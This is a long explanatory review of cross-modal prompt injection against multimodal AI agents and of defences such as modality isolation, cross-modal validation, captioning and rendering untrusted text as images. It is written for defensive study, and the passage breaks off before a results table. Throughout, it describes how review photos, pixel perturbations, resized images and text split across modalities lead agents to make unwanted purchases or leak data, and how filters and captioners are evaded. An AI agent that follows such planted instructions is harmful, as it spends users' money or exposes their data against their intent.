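# Cross-modal validation and modality isolation as defences in multimodal agents

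## What are cross-modal injection and the two defences?

A multimodal agent is an AI system that takes in several types of input, called modalities, such as text, images, sound, video and sensor readings. It acts on them by clicking, typing or calling other software. The agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that predicts how a sequence of text continues, extended to handle sequences that also contain pictures or audio. People use such agents to shop, sort e-mail and operate phones.

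Prompt injection is an attack in which crafted input makes a model follow instructions that its developer or user never intended. In the direct form, the attacker types to the model. In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't need direct access to the model, and instead plants the instruction in a web page, e-mail or file that an agent reads while working for someone else. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites EchoLeak, a mid-2025 flaw that meant infected e-mails could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without any action by its user.

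Early work on indirect prompt injection dealt with text that an application retrieved. *MPIDetector* (2026) traces how the attacks spread to harmless-looking images that carry instructions, and then to changes in a web page's appearance that mislead agents but that people do not notice. A cross-modal injection is one that arrives through a modality other than text or is spread over several modalities.

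Attackers already use text-based injection outside the laboratory. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises scans of the open web by Google and the security firm Forcepoint. Google saw malicious cases rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Forcepoint found a page with a fully specified PayPal transaction meant for agents that can make payments. All the examples in the article hide instructions in text, such as one-pixel lettering or comments in a page's code. The evidence on images below comes from researchers' own tests.

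### The loop, and how a picture enters it

An agent repeatedly observes, decides and acts. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes this loop for a web agent that works from screenshots alone. At each step, the model receives a prompt (the developer's standing instructions plus the user's request), the history of earlier screenshots and actions, and the current screenshot. It produces the next action in words, such as "click Buy again", and other software turns them into a click at a particular spot. The screen changes, and the loop starts over.

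Many agents also receive a structured description of what is on the screen. For a web page this is the DOM (document object model), a tree of the page's headings, links, buttons and text. The accessibility tree does a similar job for any screen, and exists mainly so that screen readers can serve blind users. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the web agent SeeAct as using the screenshot to phrase the next action and consulting the DOM only afterwards, to find the element to click. The phone agents tested in *MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) take in the screenshot and the accessibility tree together at every step. Neither the screenshot nor the structured description is a trusted copy of the other, because the words of a message posted by a stranger appear in both.

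A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each converted into a list of numbers called an embedding. An image has to be converted into the same form before the model can use it. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how this works in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which gives 256 visual tokens. A final step projects each visual token to the width of the language model's own embeddings and inserts it into the prompt. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls the results "pseudo-tokens". The model then processes everything as one sequence, and the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) says the only difference is that some tokens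 are vision tokens and the rest are text.

Each visual token in Gemma covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a thumbnail of 224 by 224 pixels on a shop page takes up about 16 of the image's 256 tokens. These enter the sequence with the same status as the tokens for the shop's price and the user's request.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a formal argument. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each position updates itself by taking a weighted sum over other positions (the mechanism is called attention). At a position that helps decide on a tool call, the sum splits into a part from trusted tokens and a part from untrusted ones. As long as the untrusted tokens carry any weight, they enter the decision. Could the model learn to tell the two apart and discount the untrusted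 part? The lowest error that any method can reach, when both kinds are equally common, is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if trusted and untrusted representations never overlap and 0 if they are identical. For text at the point of entry some overlap is certain, because the word "buy" has the same embedding in the user's request and in a stranger's review. For the deeper layers Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it.

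A vector from the vision encoder may well be recognisable as coming from a picture, but that would reveal only its modality, not who made the picture.

Developers use delimiters to mark where an image or a quoted document begins and ends. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts that such labels make injection harder, but objects that they impose a distinction the underlying technology lacks, since the model only predicts the next token. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise calls delimiters useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points to attacks that succeed even when the model has been trained to respect delimiters.

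### A shopping agent and a review photo

As a running example, suppose a user types, "Reorder the coffee filters I bought last month." The agent opens an honest shop's product page and scrolls past the customer reviews to reach the order button. One review includes a photo of the packet and a card with an instruction for shopping assistants to buy a different seller's filters instead.

Dai and colleagues study nearly this situation. The platform is trustworthy, and a merchant or advertiser controls the picture in one bounded region of the page. They cannot change the shop's buttons, the DOM or the agent's prompt, but they can attack through the picture because the agent takes in the whole screen.

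The instruction in this example is readable text that anyone looking at the photo would see. Optical character recognition (OCR) software can extract the text for a filter to search, but the filter finds nothing when a picture conveys an instruction without letters. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* reports that models interpreted pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe as "print hello world" and wrote the program. It also reports that they turned a picture of a cat beside a document into the `cat` command, which displays a file.

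The photo could also look entirely ordinary. An attacker can compute a perturbation, a pattern of small pixel changes that shifts the model's output without a human viewer noticing. Dai and colleagues build product and advertising images of this kind, which push the agent towards a next action of the attacker's choosing. They assume that the attacker has full access to the open-source model inside the agent while preparing the image, which would not hold for most commercial models. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, 2026) shows that altering only the image can also change how the model interprets the text next to it.

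The reviewer could also split the instruction between the typed review and the photo, so that neither part is suspicious alone. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) outlines a version that uses text, image and sound but does not test it. The next section covers measurements of split attacks. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes a related carrier, an instruction that becomes active only when the system translates one modality into another.

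### Isolation and validation

Modality isolation processes each modality in a separate component and limits what that component can pass to the rest of the agent. In the review photo example, the image component would be allowed to answer only a narrow question, such as whether the packet holds the right size of filter, so the card's wording would never reach the component that makes the purchase.

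Cross-modal validation compares information about the same thing from two modalities, or from two models, and stops the agent or raises a flag when they disagree. In the review photo example, validation would compare the photo with the typed review or the page's code, and stop the agent if the photo contains an instruction to make a purchase that neither mentions.

The two defences have different kinds of support. Pant and colleagues' impossibility result exempts any system that keeps trusted and untrusted content in separate encoders with tightly constrained interfaces, or that leaves decisions on tool calls to a mechanism outside the model. Isolation can be built to fit that exemption, but its effectiveness then depends on how narrow the interface is. If the component that processes the photo passes on a free-form description, it also passes on the card's words as text.

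Validation assumes that an attacker cannot make both accounts of the screen agree. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests two versions, one that checks a model's reading of the screenshot against the DOM and one that asks a second, independent model. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues expect any such defence for screen-operating agents to remain probabilistic. Wang and colleagues put the same injected instruction in the screenshot only, in the structured description only, or in both, across 108 cases on an emulated Android phone. In 30 of the cases, the attack failed through each channel alone but succeeded through both together. Putting the instruction twice in one channel had less effect, so repetition alone does not explain the result. Agreement between the channels may mean only that both contain the attacker's text, and in these tests it made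 the agent more likely to follow the injected instruction.

### Separating by modality is not separating by trust

What makes the card dangerous is that a stranger wrote it. That it came as a picture is incidental.

| | From the user | From a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The request to reorder the filters | A typed review; a seller's description |
| Image | The user's own photo of the empty packet | The review photo with the card |

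Modality isolation separates the rows of this table, but safety requires separating the columns. This is trust isolation, which sorts inputs by who could have written them, whatever their modality. An input's modality doesn't settle whether it can be trusted, since a typed page can be hostile and a photograph can be the clearest statement of what the user wants. A screenshot is harder still to handle, because it puts the shop's price, an advertisement and the reviewer's card into one image, so no rule about images can treat them differently.

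For some agents, the distinction between modality and source hardly matters in practice. If the user only types and everything else arrives as screenshots, the two match, so keeping images away from the planner also keeps third-party content away from it. They no longer match once the user attaches a photo or the agent reads a page's text.

Researchers on agent security mostly classify inputs by whether they are trusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats the developer's instructions and the user's direct input as trusted, and everything else as untrusted, including tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents. Wang and colleagues use much the same rule for phones. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the rule fails when a user is tricked into pasting a stranger's text, which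 is then mislabelled as trusted.

Labels can also be lost inside a system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own protection against injection, and asked the group to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A planted line in the database ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instruction to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and e-mailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The content was all text, so a modality check would not have caught it. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% once the agents also passed untrusted values through a separate channel.

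David C cites a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent that has read a stranger's review should then be able to do no more than the stranger could, so it could not spend the user's money even if the user had asked it to buy something. One way to avoid this problem is the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and has access to the tools while another reads the untrusted content and has no tools.

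### New steps and false values

An injection can do harm in two ways, and defences that stop one may not stop the other. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the values those calls return. An agent has control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a plan derived only from the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted content may still select among the plan's existing branches, but it cannot add new ones.

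Suppose the plan for the filters is to open the order history, find the item, open its page, check the price and buy it. If the card makes the agent add a gift card to the basket, it has attacked the control flow. If the five steps run as planned but the "find the item" step returns the other seller's listing, the card has attacked the data flow, because the plan is intact but a value in it is false. In both cases, the user pays the wrong seller.

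For text-based tools, a rule can often catch a false value, for example by allowing e-mail only to addresses the user has approved. Foerster and colleagues explain that agents that operate a screen are harder to protect this way because their basic action is a click at a pair of coordinates. The same click may log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what lies under it, so the click alone gives little basis for deciding whether to allow it.

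### Measuring a defence

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks that it completes. Wang and colleagues measure both from the state of the phone after each action rather than from the agent's own report of success. The two figures need to be read together, because a low attack success rate is of little use if the agent also fails at its legitimate tasks. In one of their two agent frameworks, the model GLM-4.6V had an attack success rate of 14.81%, the second lowest of nine models, but it completed none of the users' tasks under attack. In the other framework, Gemini-3-Flash had an attack success rate of 24.07% but still completed 54.63% of the tasks.

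A validator that flags suspicious pages can wrongly stop the agent on a harmless page (a false positive) or let an attack pass (a false negative). Hostile pages are presumably rare, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real attacks. If one page in 10,000 holds an attack and the validator wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones, the user gets about a hundred false alarms for each real attack. Summary scores can also hide false negatives. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, a detector with a perfect ranking score on standard benchmarks that missed 69% of attacks on another test set, and all of them once the attacker adapted to it.

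An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. The alternative is to test a defence on a fixed set of injections compiled before it existed. The two methods can give enormously different results. Narisetty and colleagues recount how Nasr and colleagues took twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time by adapting to each. Human testers reached a 100% success rate. The original figures were presumably accurate for the fixed test sets, but readers had taken them to show how well the defences would hold up against attackers.

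Attackers can also try repeatedly, as a reviewer could by posting many photos. Against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, attacks in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth, so some cases were evidently resistant to repeated attempts.

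An attack success rate of 0% may also just reflect a small number of trials. Peters-Gill and colleagues report 0% in one of their experiments, over five runs. At the usual 95% confidence, five failed attacks in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, and it takes about 300 consecutive failures to lower that bound to 1%. However, their case in that experiment rests on the design, in which the planning model never receives the planted text. The runs only confirm that the software behaves accordingly. An argument from design can provide a guarantee, within its assumptions, that no number of failed attacks can.

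Adaptive tests have limits as well. Narisetty and colleagues ran one against Progent, a system that checks each tool call against explicit privilege rules. Progent had cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2% on the fixed set, and the adaptive attack's success rate was only 2.6%. The attack was probably not well adapted to Progent, since it succeeded less often than the fixed attacks. They used one hand-written template against a small model, and they say the result is consistent with such rules being harder to beat than detectors but does not establish it.

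## Is a separate filter for each input type enough?

The simplest way to isolate modalities is to give each one its own filter. One filter checks text, another checks images, and a third checks the model's output before the agent acts on it. This is the weakest form of isolation, because any input that passes its filter goes to the same model as everything else, with no limit on how it can affect the decision. The practical advantage is that a developer can add filters to an existing agent without retraining its model.

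### Two sanitisers, a validator and a ledger

*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) describes an elaborate version for agents built with LangChain, a software library that connects language models to tools and to one another. Suppose the shopping agent from the previous section opens the page with the review photo.

1. The text sanitiser cuts the page's text into short spans. A classifier estimates whether each span tries to override the agent's instructions, and the sanitiser turns that estimate into a trust score. It rewrites or deletes the spans that look like overrides.
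2. The visual sanitiser runs OCR on the photo, reads the metadata stored in the file and looks for anomalies that might indicate hidden data. For the anomaly check it uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to compute an embedding for each patch. Every patch gets a trust score, and the sanitiser blurs or blanks out the low-scoring ones.
3. Both sanitisers write to a shared provenance ledger. For each span and patch, the ledger holds the modality, the source, the trust score and, as content moves between agents, a record of what it influenced.
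4. Just before the prompt goes to the main model, a second pass looks up each span in the ledger and weakens or removes those with low scores. It also applies a mask that reduces the attention the model gives them.
5. The output validator checks the model's answer for policy violations and leaked secrets, then estimates how much low-trust content contributed to it. If the contribution is large, the validator asks for a new answer under a tighter mask. Tool calls wait for its approval.

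This should work against the card in the review photo. The lettering is legible, so OCR extracts the sentence, and the visual sanitiser can remove that part of the picture.

The ledger looks like the most useful component, since trust isolation needs a record of who supplied each piece of content. But the published algorithms record the source in the ledger without using it to calculate trust scores. The text sanitiser bases a span's score on the classifier's estimate alone, and the visual sanitiser bases a patch's score on the OCR text, the metadata and the anomaly check. A high score therefore means only that the content did not look like an attack, and a stranger's review can score as high as the user's own request.

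This weakens the later stages too. The second pass mainly checks spans with low scores, and so does the validator when it estimates influence. If the first sanitiser classifies an injection as harmless, both will miss it. The validator's scan for policy violations and secrets doesn't depend on the scores, but buying coffee filters from the wrong seller doesn't violate any obvious policy. Syed and colleagues propose that the software that runs tools should use the ledger to block unsafe calls, but they don't specify the rules, which could have used the source field.

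Parts of the design also need access to the model's internals, because the mask changes the model's attention and the influence estimate comes from attention patterns or gradients. The prototype runs on either GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's API, or an open model such as LLaVA. The API exposes neither attention weights nor gradients, so these parts could not work as described with GPT-4o-mini. The paper does not report which model produced its results.

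### What the 94% measures

Syed and colleagues report that their framework detected 94% of multimodal injections, compared with 52% for keyword filtering, 61% for filtering only the output and 66% for fine-tuning the model for safety. On harmless tasks, the framework scored 96%, compared with 94% for a single vision-language model.

The paper does not name its test set or give its size. The size matters because if there were 50 attacks, for example, 94% would mean 47 detections, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 99%. The paper also does not say how many of the attacks used images, or how the images carried them. It uses "detection accuracy" and "detection rate" for the same figure, but a detection rate counts only attacks, while accuracy also counts harmless inputs. Readers therefore cannot work out how often the filters raised a false alarm.

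The baselines were easy to beat. Syed and colleagues write in their own literature review that paraphrasing easily bypasses keyword filtering and that output filtering misses visual payloads. If many of the test attacks were pictures of text, almost any system with OCR would have outperformed the baselines. A more informative baseline would have been OCR followed by the same text classifier, with no ledger, mask or validator. Syed and colleagues report no such comparison, and they did not test the system with each component removed in turn, so the ledger may have contributed nothing to the 94% result.

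A second result is that "trust leakage", a measure of how far low-trust content influences the output, fell from 0.24 to 0.07. The measure counts only content that the sanitisers have already scored as suspicious, so an injection they missed would add nothing to it, even if it took over the agent completely.

The paper describes no adaptive attack. Given how badly the twelve defences recounted in the previous section did once attackers adapted to them, there is little reason to expect the 94% to hold up against one. Even if it did, it would offer limited protection against attackers who can easily try many times. If each hostile photo had an independent 6% chance of passing, a reviewer who posted a dozen would have slightly better than even odds of getting at least one through (though the model might still ignore it). The paper lists "Multimodal Provable Safety" first among its security properties,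 but this means only that every input passes through a sanitiser, and the paper doesn't prove that the sanitisers catch what they should.

### An instruction spread over several inputs

Better classifiers would raise the detection rate, but they would not remove a limit that comes from running the filters separately. Let $A$ be the set of texts that the text filter accepts and $B$ the set of images that the image filter accepts. A page with text $t$ and image $v$ passes when both filters accept their part, so the pages that pass form the product set

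$$A \times B = \{(t, v) : t \in A,\ v \in B\}.$$

A text and an image may be harmful together even though each also appears on harmless pages beside something else. If the filters accept those pages, the text is in $A$ and the image is in $B$, so the harmful pair also passes. The filters can block the pair only by also blocking some of the harmless pages.

For example, a typed review might recommend switching to the product in the photo, while the photo shows another seller's packet. Reviews and photos like these are each common in shops, and the agent can learn what to buy instead only by combining the two.

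This argument doesn't apply to the output validator, which examines the result of combining the two inputs. In this case, however, the result is an order for coffee filters, which is what the user asked for. The validator could flag the order only if it had information about which seller the user intended.

In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested their CrossInject attack, which targets several inputs at once. They built one agent that writes recipes from photos of ingredients and another that writes poems about landscape photos, and ran each on two open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. The attacker tried to make the agent do an unrelated job, such as editing a text or classifying the sentiment of a sentence.

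The attack had three parts. A document or web page that the agent consulted contained the instruction in plain words. The attackers added a computed string of text to the typed command. They also made small pixel changes to the image so that a vision encoder would represent it much like a picture of the malicious task. They prepared the string and the image on publicly available models, without access to the parameters of the agent's model. This is a more realistic assumption than the full access that Dai and colleagues gave their attacker.

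In the main results, which cover 16 combinations of agent, model, task and source, CrossInject succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the plain instruction alone. An earlier attack that worked only through computed text averaged 22%, and an earlier one that worked only through the image never succeeded.

Wang, Ying and colleagues claim a gain of at least 26.4% over existing methods. That number matches the gain on web pages over the average of the plain instruction and the text-only attack. Across all 16 combinations, the gain is 21 percentage points over the plain instruction, which is the strongest of the three alternatives on average.

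They also removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed, using the sentiment task and the local document. The figures below are averages of their results over the two agents and two models.

| Parts of the attack | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction in the document | 49% |
| Instruction and computed string | 72% |
| Instruction and altered image | 71% |
| All three | 90% |

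Adding either the string or the altered image to the plain instruction raises success by a little over 20 points, and adding both raises it by about 40, so the two appear to contribute more or less independently. The specific changes to the image did matter. When Wang, Ying and colleagues replaced them with random noise of the same strength, success fell to 71%, about the same as with no altered image.

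These results do not directly show that an attack can get past separate filters, because the experiments tested no filter and some parts of CrossInject do not look harmless. A text filter could find the plain instruction in the document, and it might flag the computed string as well. An attacker who can only post reviews also cannot add a string to the user's command, which leaves the 71% version. The *MobileInject* phone tests have a similar limitation, because each channel carried the full instruction and a filter on either one could have detected it. The argument about pairs that pass both filters is logically sound, but these experiments don't show how often attackers can find such pairs in practice.

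Wang, Ying and colleagues tested two countermeasures: inserting a reminder of the agent's role into the document and blurring the image. Average attack success fell from 90% to 84% with the reminder, 88% with the blur and 81% with both. Blurring, at least at the one strength tested, left most of the attack's effect in place, so a visual sanitiser that blurs suspicious patches, as Syed and colleagues' may do, may offer little protection. Blanking out a patch would remove the attacker's pixels entirely.

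A small test with a physical vehicle suggests the same thing. Its driving model was told to obey traffic rules and normally turned off at a stop sign. The plain instruction, given as a command, made it drive on in 4 of 10 runs. Adding the computed text and an altered sign raised this to 9 of 10. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

### When the filter and the model receive different things

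An image filter can also miss an instruction contained entirely in one image. OCR returns characters, while the model receives visual tokens, which may convey things that the characters do not. NVIDIA explains that older image attacks put words on objects such as T-shirts and signs, where OCR has something to extract. Models that take image embeddings directly into their main sequence made it possible to look for attacks with no hidden text. A text filter placed after OCR would receive an empty string for NVIDIA's wordless pictures from the previous section. Curved, faint or partly covered lettering can cause a milder version of this failure if OCR garbles words that the model still recognises.

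CrossInject changed an image's pixels without adding lettering, so OCR had nothing to extract, yet the changes raised the success rate of a plain text instruction from 49% to 71%. The earlier image-only attack succeeded 0% of the time against the same agents. On these models, which are old by current standards, the hidden content in the image strengthened an instruction that also arrived as text, but there is no sign that it could have replaced one.

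Syed and colleagues use a CLIP-based anomaly check as well as OCR, and it might detect such an image. But Wang, Ying and colleagues prepared their images using CLIP and similar encoders. An attacker who can tune an image until CLIP associates it with the wrong task can presumably also try to make it pass the anomaly check, though neither paper tests this.

Resizing creates another gap, because a filter that checks the original file is checking a different picture from the one the model receives. Gemma 3's vision encoder takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, and a phone photo may be 4,000 by 3,000. Shrinking the whole photo to fit leaves about one pixel for every 15 in the original, and what those pixels show depends on how the software averages or discards the original ones.

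NHIMG's *Multimodal prompt injection turns images into AI tool abuse* describes a demonstration by the security firm Trail of Bits in which instructions hidden in images took effect after the images were resized. The instructions triggered unintended tool calls in systems including Google's Gemini CLI and Google Assistant, and in one case sent Google Calendar data to an outside address.

A developer who runs the model can fix the resizing problem by filtering the image after the last resize, immediately before the vision encoder. This is harder with a model behind a commercial interface, because the provider may resize the image after the developer has filtered it. Syed and colleagues' algorithm runs OCR on the image as it arrives, and their paper does not mention later resizing.

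The gap between OCR and the vision encoder would remain in any case. The demonstrations from NVIDIA and Trail of Bits show that filters can miss what the model picks up, but they do not measure how often a particular OCR program misses text that a particular model understands. Any such rate would soon be out of date, because the gap widens if the model gets better at recognising difficult text and the OCR program stays the same. A developer could avoid the mismatch by giving the agent only the extracted text, but that is a different defence with its own weaknesses.

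### What OWASP advises

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes application security guidance, which auditors and corporate buyers often treat as a baseline. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes a scenario in which an attacker hides a prompt in an image beside harmless text, and a model that processes the two together changes its behaviour. In another scenario, a résumé contains a malicious prompt split into pieces, which combine when a model evaluates the candidate. This second attack uses only text, yet it can get past a filter that scores text span by span.

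OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its top ten risks for LLM applications on August 3, 2026. According to a summary by Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, the new entry on prompt injection now explicitly covers cross-modal attacks and lists images and audio tracks among the routes for injection. The entry also notes that language models have no clean equivalent of the parameterised query, which databases use to distinguish commands from values.

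Prompt injection still comes first in the ranking, which gives three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to recorded incidents. By incident count alone, it would have dropped out of the top ten. The project's leaders attribute the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard against injection that few clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom used injection or victims seldom noticed it. The explanation looks especially doubtful for images, since Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) accepts it but also describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended.

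The new edition, as Invicti quotes it, advises developers to stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled and to design the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when the model is fooled. For example, a rule could limit the shopping agent to sellers in the user's order history. This would stop it from buying from the other seller even if every filter on the page's text and images had failed.

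## Does converting one input type into another remove an injection?

A developer can keep an image away from the model that decides on actions altogether, in case a filter and the model pick up different things from it. A separate component, the converter, turns the image into text, and the model receives only that text. The converter can be an OCR program or a captioner (a vision model that writes a description). Unlike separate filters, this design limits what information from the image can affect the decision.

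Conversion should work well against pixel perturbations aimed at the deciding model, because that model never processes the pixels. The attack would have to work on the converter too. Conversion would not remove the sentence on the card in the review photo, because OCR or a thorough captioner would pass it on as text.

### Words that survive the conversion

Converting an image to text may even make an injection more likely to succeed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, planted commands in documents and asked models questions about the documents. One test used commands to add a marker to the answer or to put the answer in a particular format. Across 89 documents, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, carried out 71.0% of these commands when given the original text, 1.1% when given images of the same pages, and 41.8% when given OCR transcripts of those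 images. Adding OCR to protect this model would therefore have made these injections nearly forty times as likely to succeed.

The result depends on the command. When told to replace its whole answer with a fixed phrase, Qwen complied 98.7% of the time if the injection was in text and 78.0% if it was in an image. OCR would therefore have removed much less protection against this command.

A developer could narrow the interface by letting the converter return only a number or a choice from a list, as some quarantined models do.

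Conversion also loses information. A caption of a shop page may mention an order button without giving its position, which an agent needs if it clicks on coordinates. Conversion therefore suits pictures within a page better than whole screenshots.

### The converter as a target

The converter is a model that an attacker can try to control. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested this on working copies of a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. They wrote 200 tasks in which the attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller. In the image attacks, the attacker could slightly change the pixels of one picture, which filled less than 5% of the page.

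The agent's planner was GPT-4o, a closed model. In one version, a separate captioner with published parameters described the page's images. The attacker used those parameters to compute a picture that would make the captioner write a sentence the attacker had chosen. In the other versions, the attacker had no access to any model in the agent and tuned the picture on CLIP encoders instead.

| Agent | Captions carrying the attacker's content | Attack success rate |
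|---|---|---|
| Separate open captioner | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o writes its own captions | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | n/a | 10% |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of adding a converter, because the attacker knew more about the open captioner than about GPT-4o. It does show that an open captioner can bring the success rate of an image attack most of the way to the 40% that an attacker achieved by typing the injection into a listing.

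These agents used captions to improve performance, and GPT-4o received each caption alongside the screenshot, so this was not modality isolation. A planner that saw only the caption would have no image to check it against. Wu and colleagues did not test that arrangement, but the 92% figure is an upper bound on the attack's success rate there, reached if the planner acted on every caption.

Some of the attacker's goals were to plant false facts about a product, such as its colour or price. The resulting caption contains no instruction that the planner could refuse. If it describes the other seller's packet as the one the user bought last month, even a planner that never follows commands from untrusted sources may order that packet. This is a data-flow attack, and conversion offers no protection once the converter has produced the false caption.

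Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the captioned agent. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to prefer images over text made no difference, and paraphrasing the untrusted text lowered attack success only from 31% to 27.5%. A better method was to have GPT-4o caption each image separately and override the existing text when the two disagreed. This brought the captioner attack's success rate close to zero, but an attacker could target the new captions instead. Wu and colleagues put the upper bound on success against this repair at 38%, the share of GPT-4o's captions that carried the attacker's content in the earlier test. The repair also needs many extra model calls, because 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

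### Captions as a safety measure

A few months earlier, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, had proposed captions as a defence. Their method, ECSO, deals with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get an answer that the model's developer trained it to refuse. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the user's question with the image in view.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
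3. If the answer looks harmful, the model writes a caption of the image with the user's question in mind.
4. The model answers again from the caption and the question, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The idea is that safety training on text still works once a caption replaces the image. On pictures of harmful phrases, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, from 48% to 90%. (The paper gives 31.7% as the starting average, but its eight category figures average 48.1%, which also fits the 42.2-point gain it reports.) Removing the image mattered, since on a second benchmark 91.8% of answers were harmless without it and 85.6% when the model had both image and caption.

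The question-specific caption in the third step limits the loss of detail. In one example, the user asked about two elephants, and a caption written for that question gave their positions. A general caption left the positions out, and the model answered wrongly.

ECSO would do little to protect the shopping agent, because it switches to the caption only after an answer looks harmful, and an order for coffee filters would not. Even if it did switch, the caption might repeat the card's instruction, and safety training gives a model no reason to refuse to buy from a particular seller.

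*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) builds a longer pipeline on the same idea. One module makes a version of the image that highlights the regions to which a vision model responds most and least strongly. Another cuts out the foreground, and a third extracts any text. GPT-4o then describes the two altered images. The pipeline combines the descriptions, the extracted text and the user's request in a prompt that instructs the protected model to act as a security auditor, refusing if the combination could lead to harmful content and otherwise answering safely.

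They tested jailbreaks on two small, older models and averaged two scoring methods, one based on refusal phrases and one on GPT-4o's judgement.

| Defence | Attack success, MiniGPT-4 | Attack success, LLaVA | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 40.7% | not reported |
| ECSO | 43.0% | 35.1% | 3–4% |
| AdaShield-A | 8.1% | 0.2% | 13–28% |
| DefenSee | 1.4% | 0.1% | 12–14% |

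AdaShield-A adds a defensive prompt to the user's request and does not process the image. On LLaVA, it achieved almost as large a reduction as DefenSee, so most of DefenSee's effect there may come from its prompt rather than the conversion. On MiniGPT-4, the pipeline appears to have contributed more. Refusing one harmless request in eight is a serious drawback in an everyday assistant.

ECSO's poor result here conflicts with the gains that Gou and colleagues reported, probably in part because the two studies used different test cases. Gou and colleagues left out five of the benchmark's 13 categories because even text-only models did badly on them, while Wang and colleagues used all 13, including legal and financial advice. Removing an image can't make a model refuse a request that it would have answered as text alone.

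DefenSee is also weak as a defence for agents because its template inserts the extracted text into the prompt word for word. The auditor would therefore receive the card's instruction in the form that Qwen followed far more often. The test set contained no such injections, and Wang and colleagues leave pixel perturbations to future work. They also skip the pipeline for inputs that resemble known harmless examples and don't resemble known malicious ones. If they measure resemblance with CLIP, as they suggest, an attacker who can tune images on CLIP could try to make a malicious image pass this check.

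### Turning untrusted text into a picture

The Qwen result suggests doing the conversion in reverse. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) describe a defence called Pictionary, which draws text that may come from an attacker as black letters on a white image before the model receives it. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions remain text. Pictionary converts all tool results because the software around the model usually can't tell which ones an attacker has influenced.

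This makes an input's modality indicate whether it is trusted. A stranger's review and the user's request would normally both arrive as text, but under Pictionary only trusted instructions do, and the review arrives as an image. The model can still read the review, so the defence depends on the model being less likely to follow instructions in images than in text.

Zhang and colleagues first checked this with 21 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, such as "write about a cat" and "write about a dog". Six models followed nearly every instruction when it was given alone, whether as text or as an image. When one instruction came as text and the other as an image, the models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the image.

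They then tested ten models on two benchmarks. DirectInject takes an article, a piece of code, a résumé or an e-mail and plants an instruction to make one of 14 unauthorised tool calls. AgentDojo plants instructions in tool results while an agent does banking, office, travel or messaging tasks. An attack counts as successful if any of seven fixed templates works. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with text, then with images.

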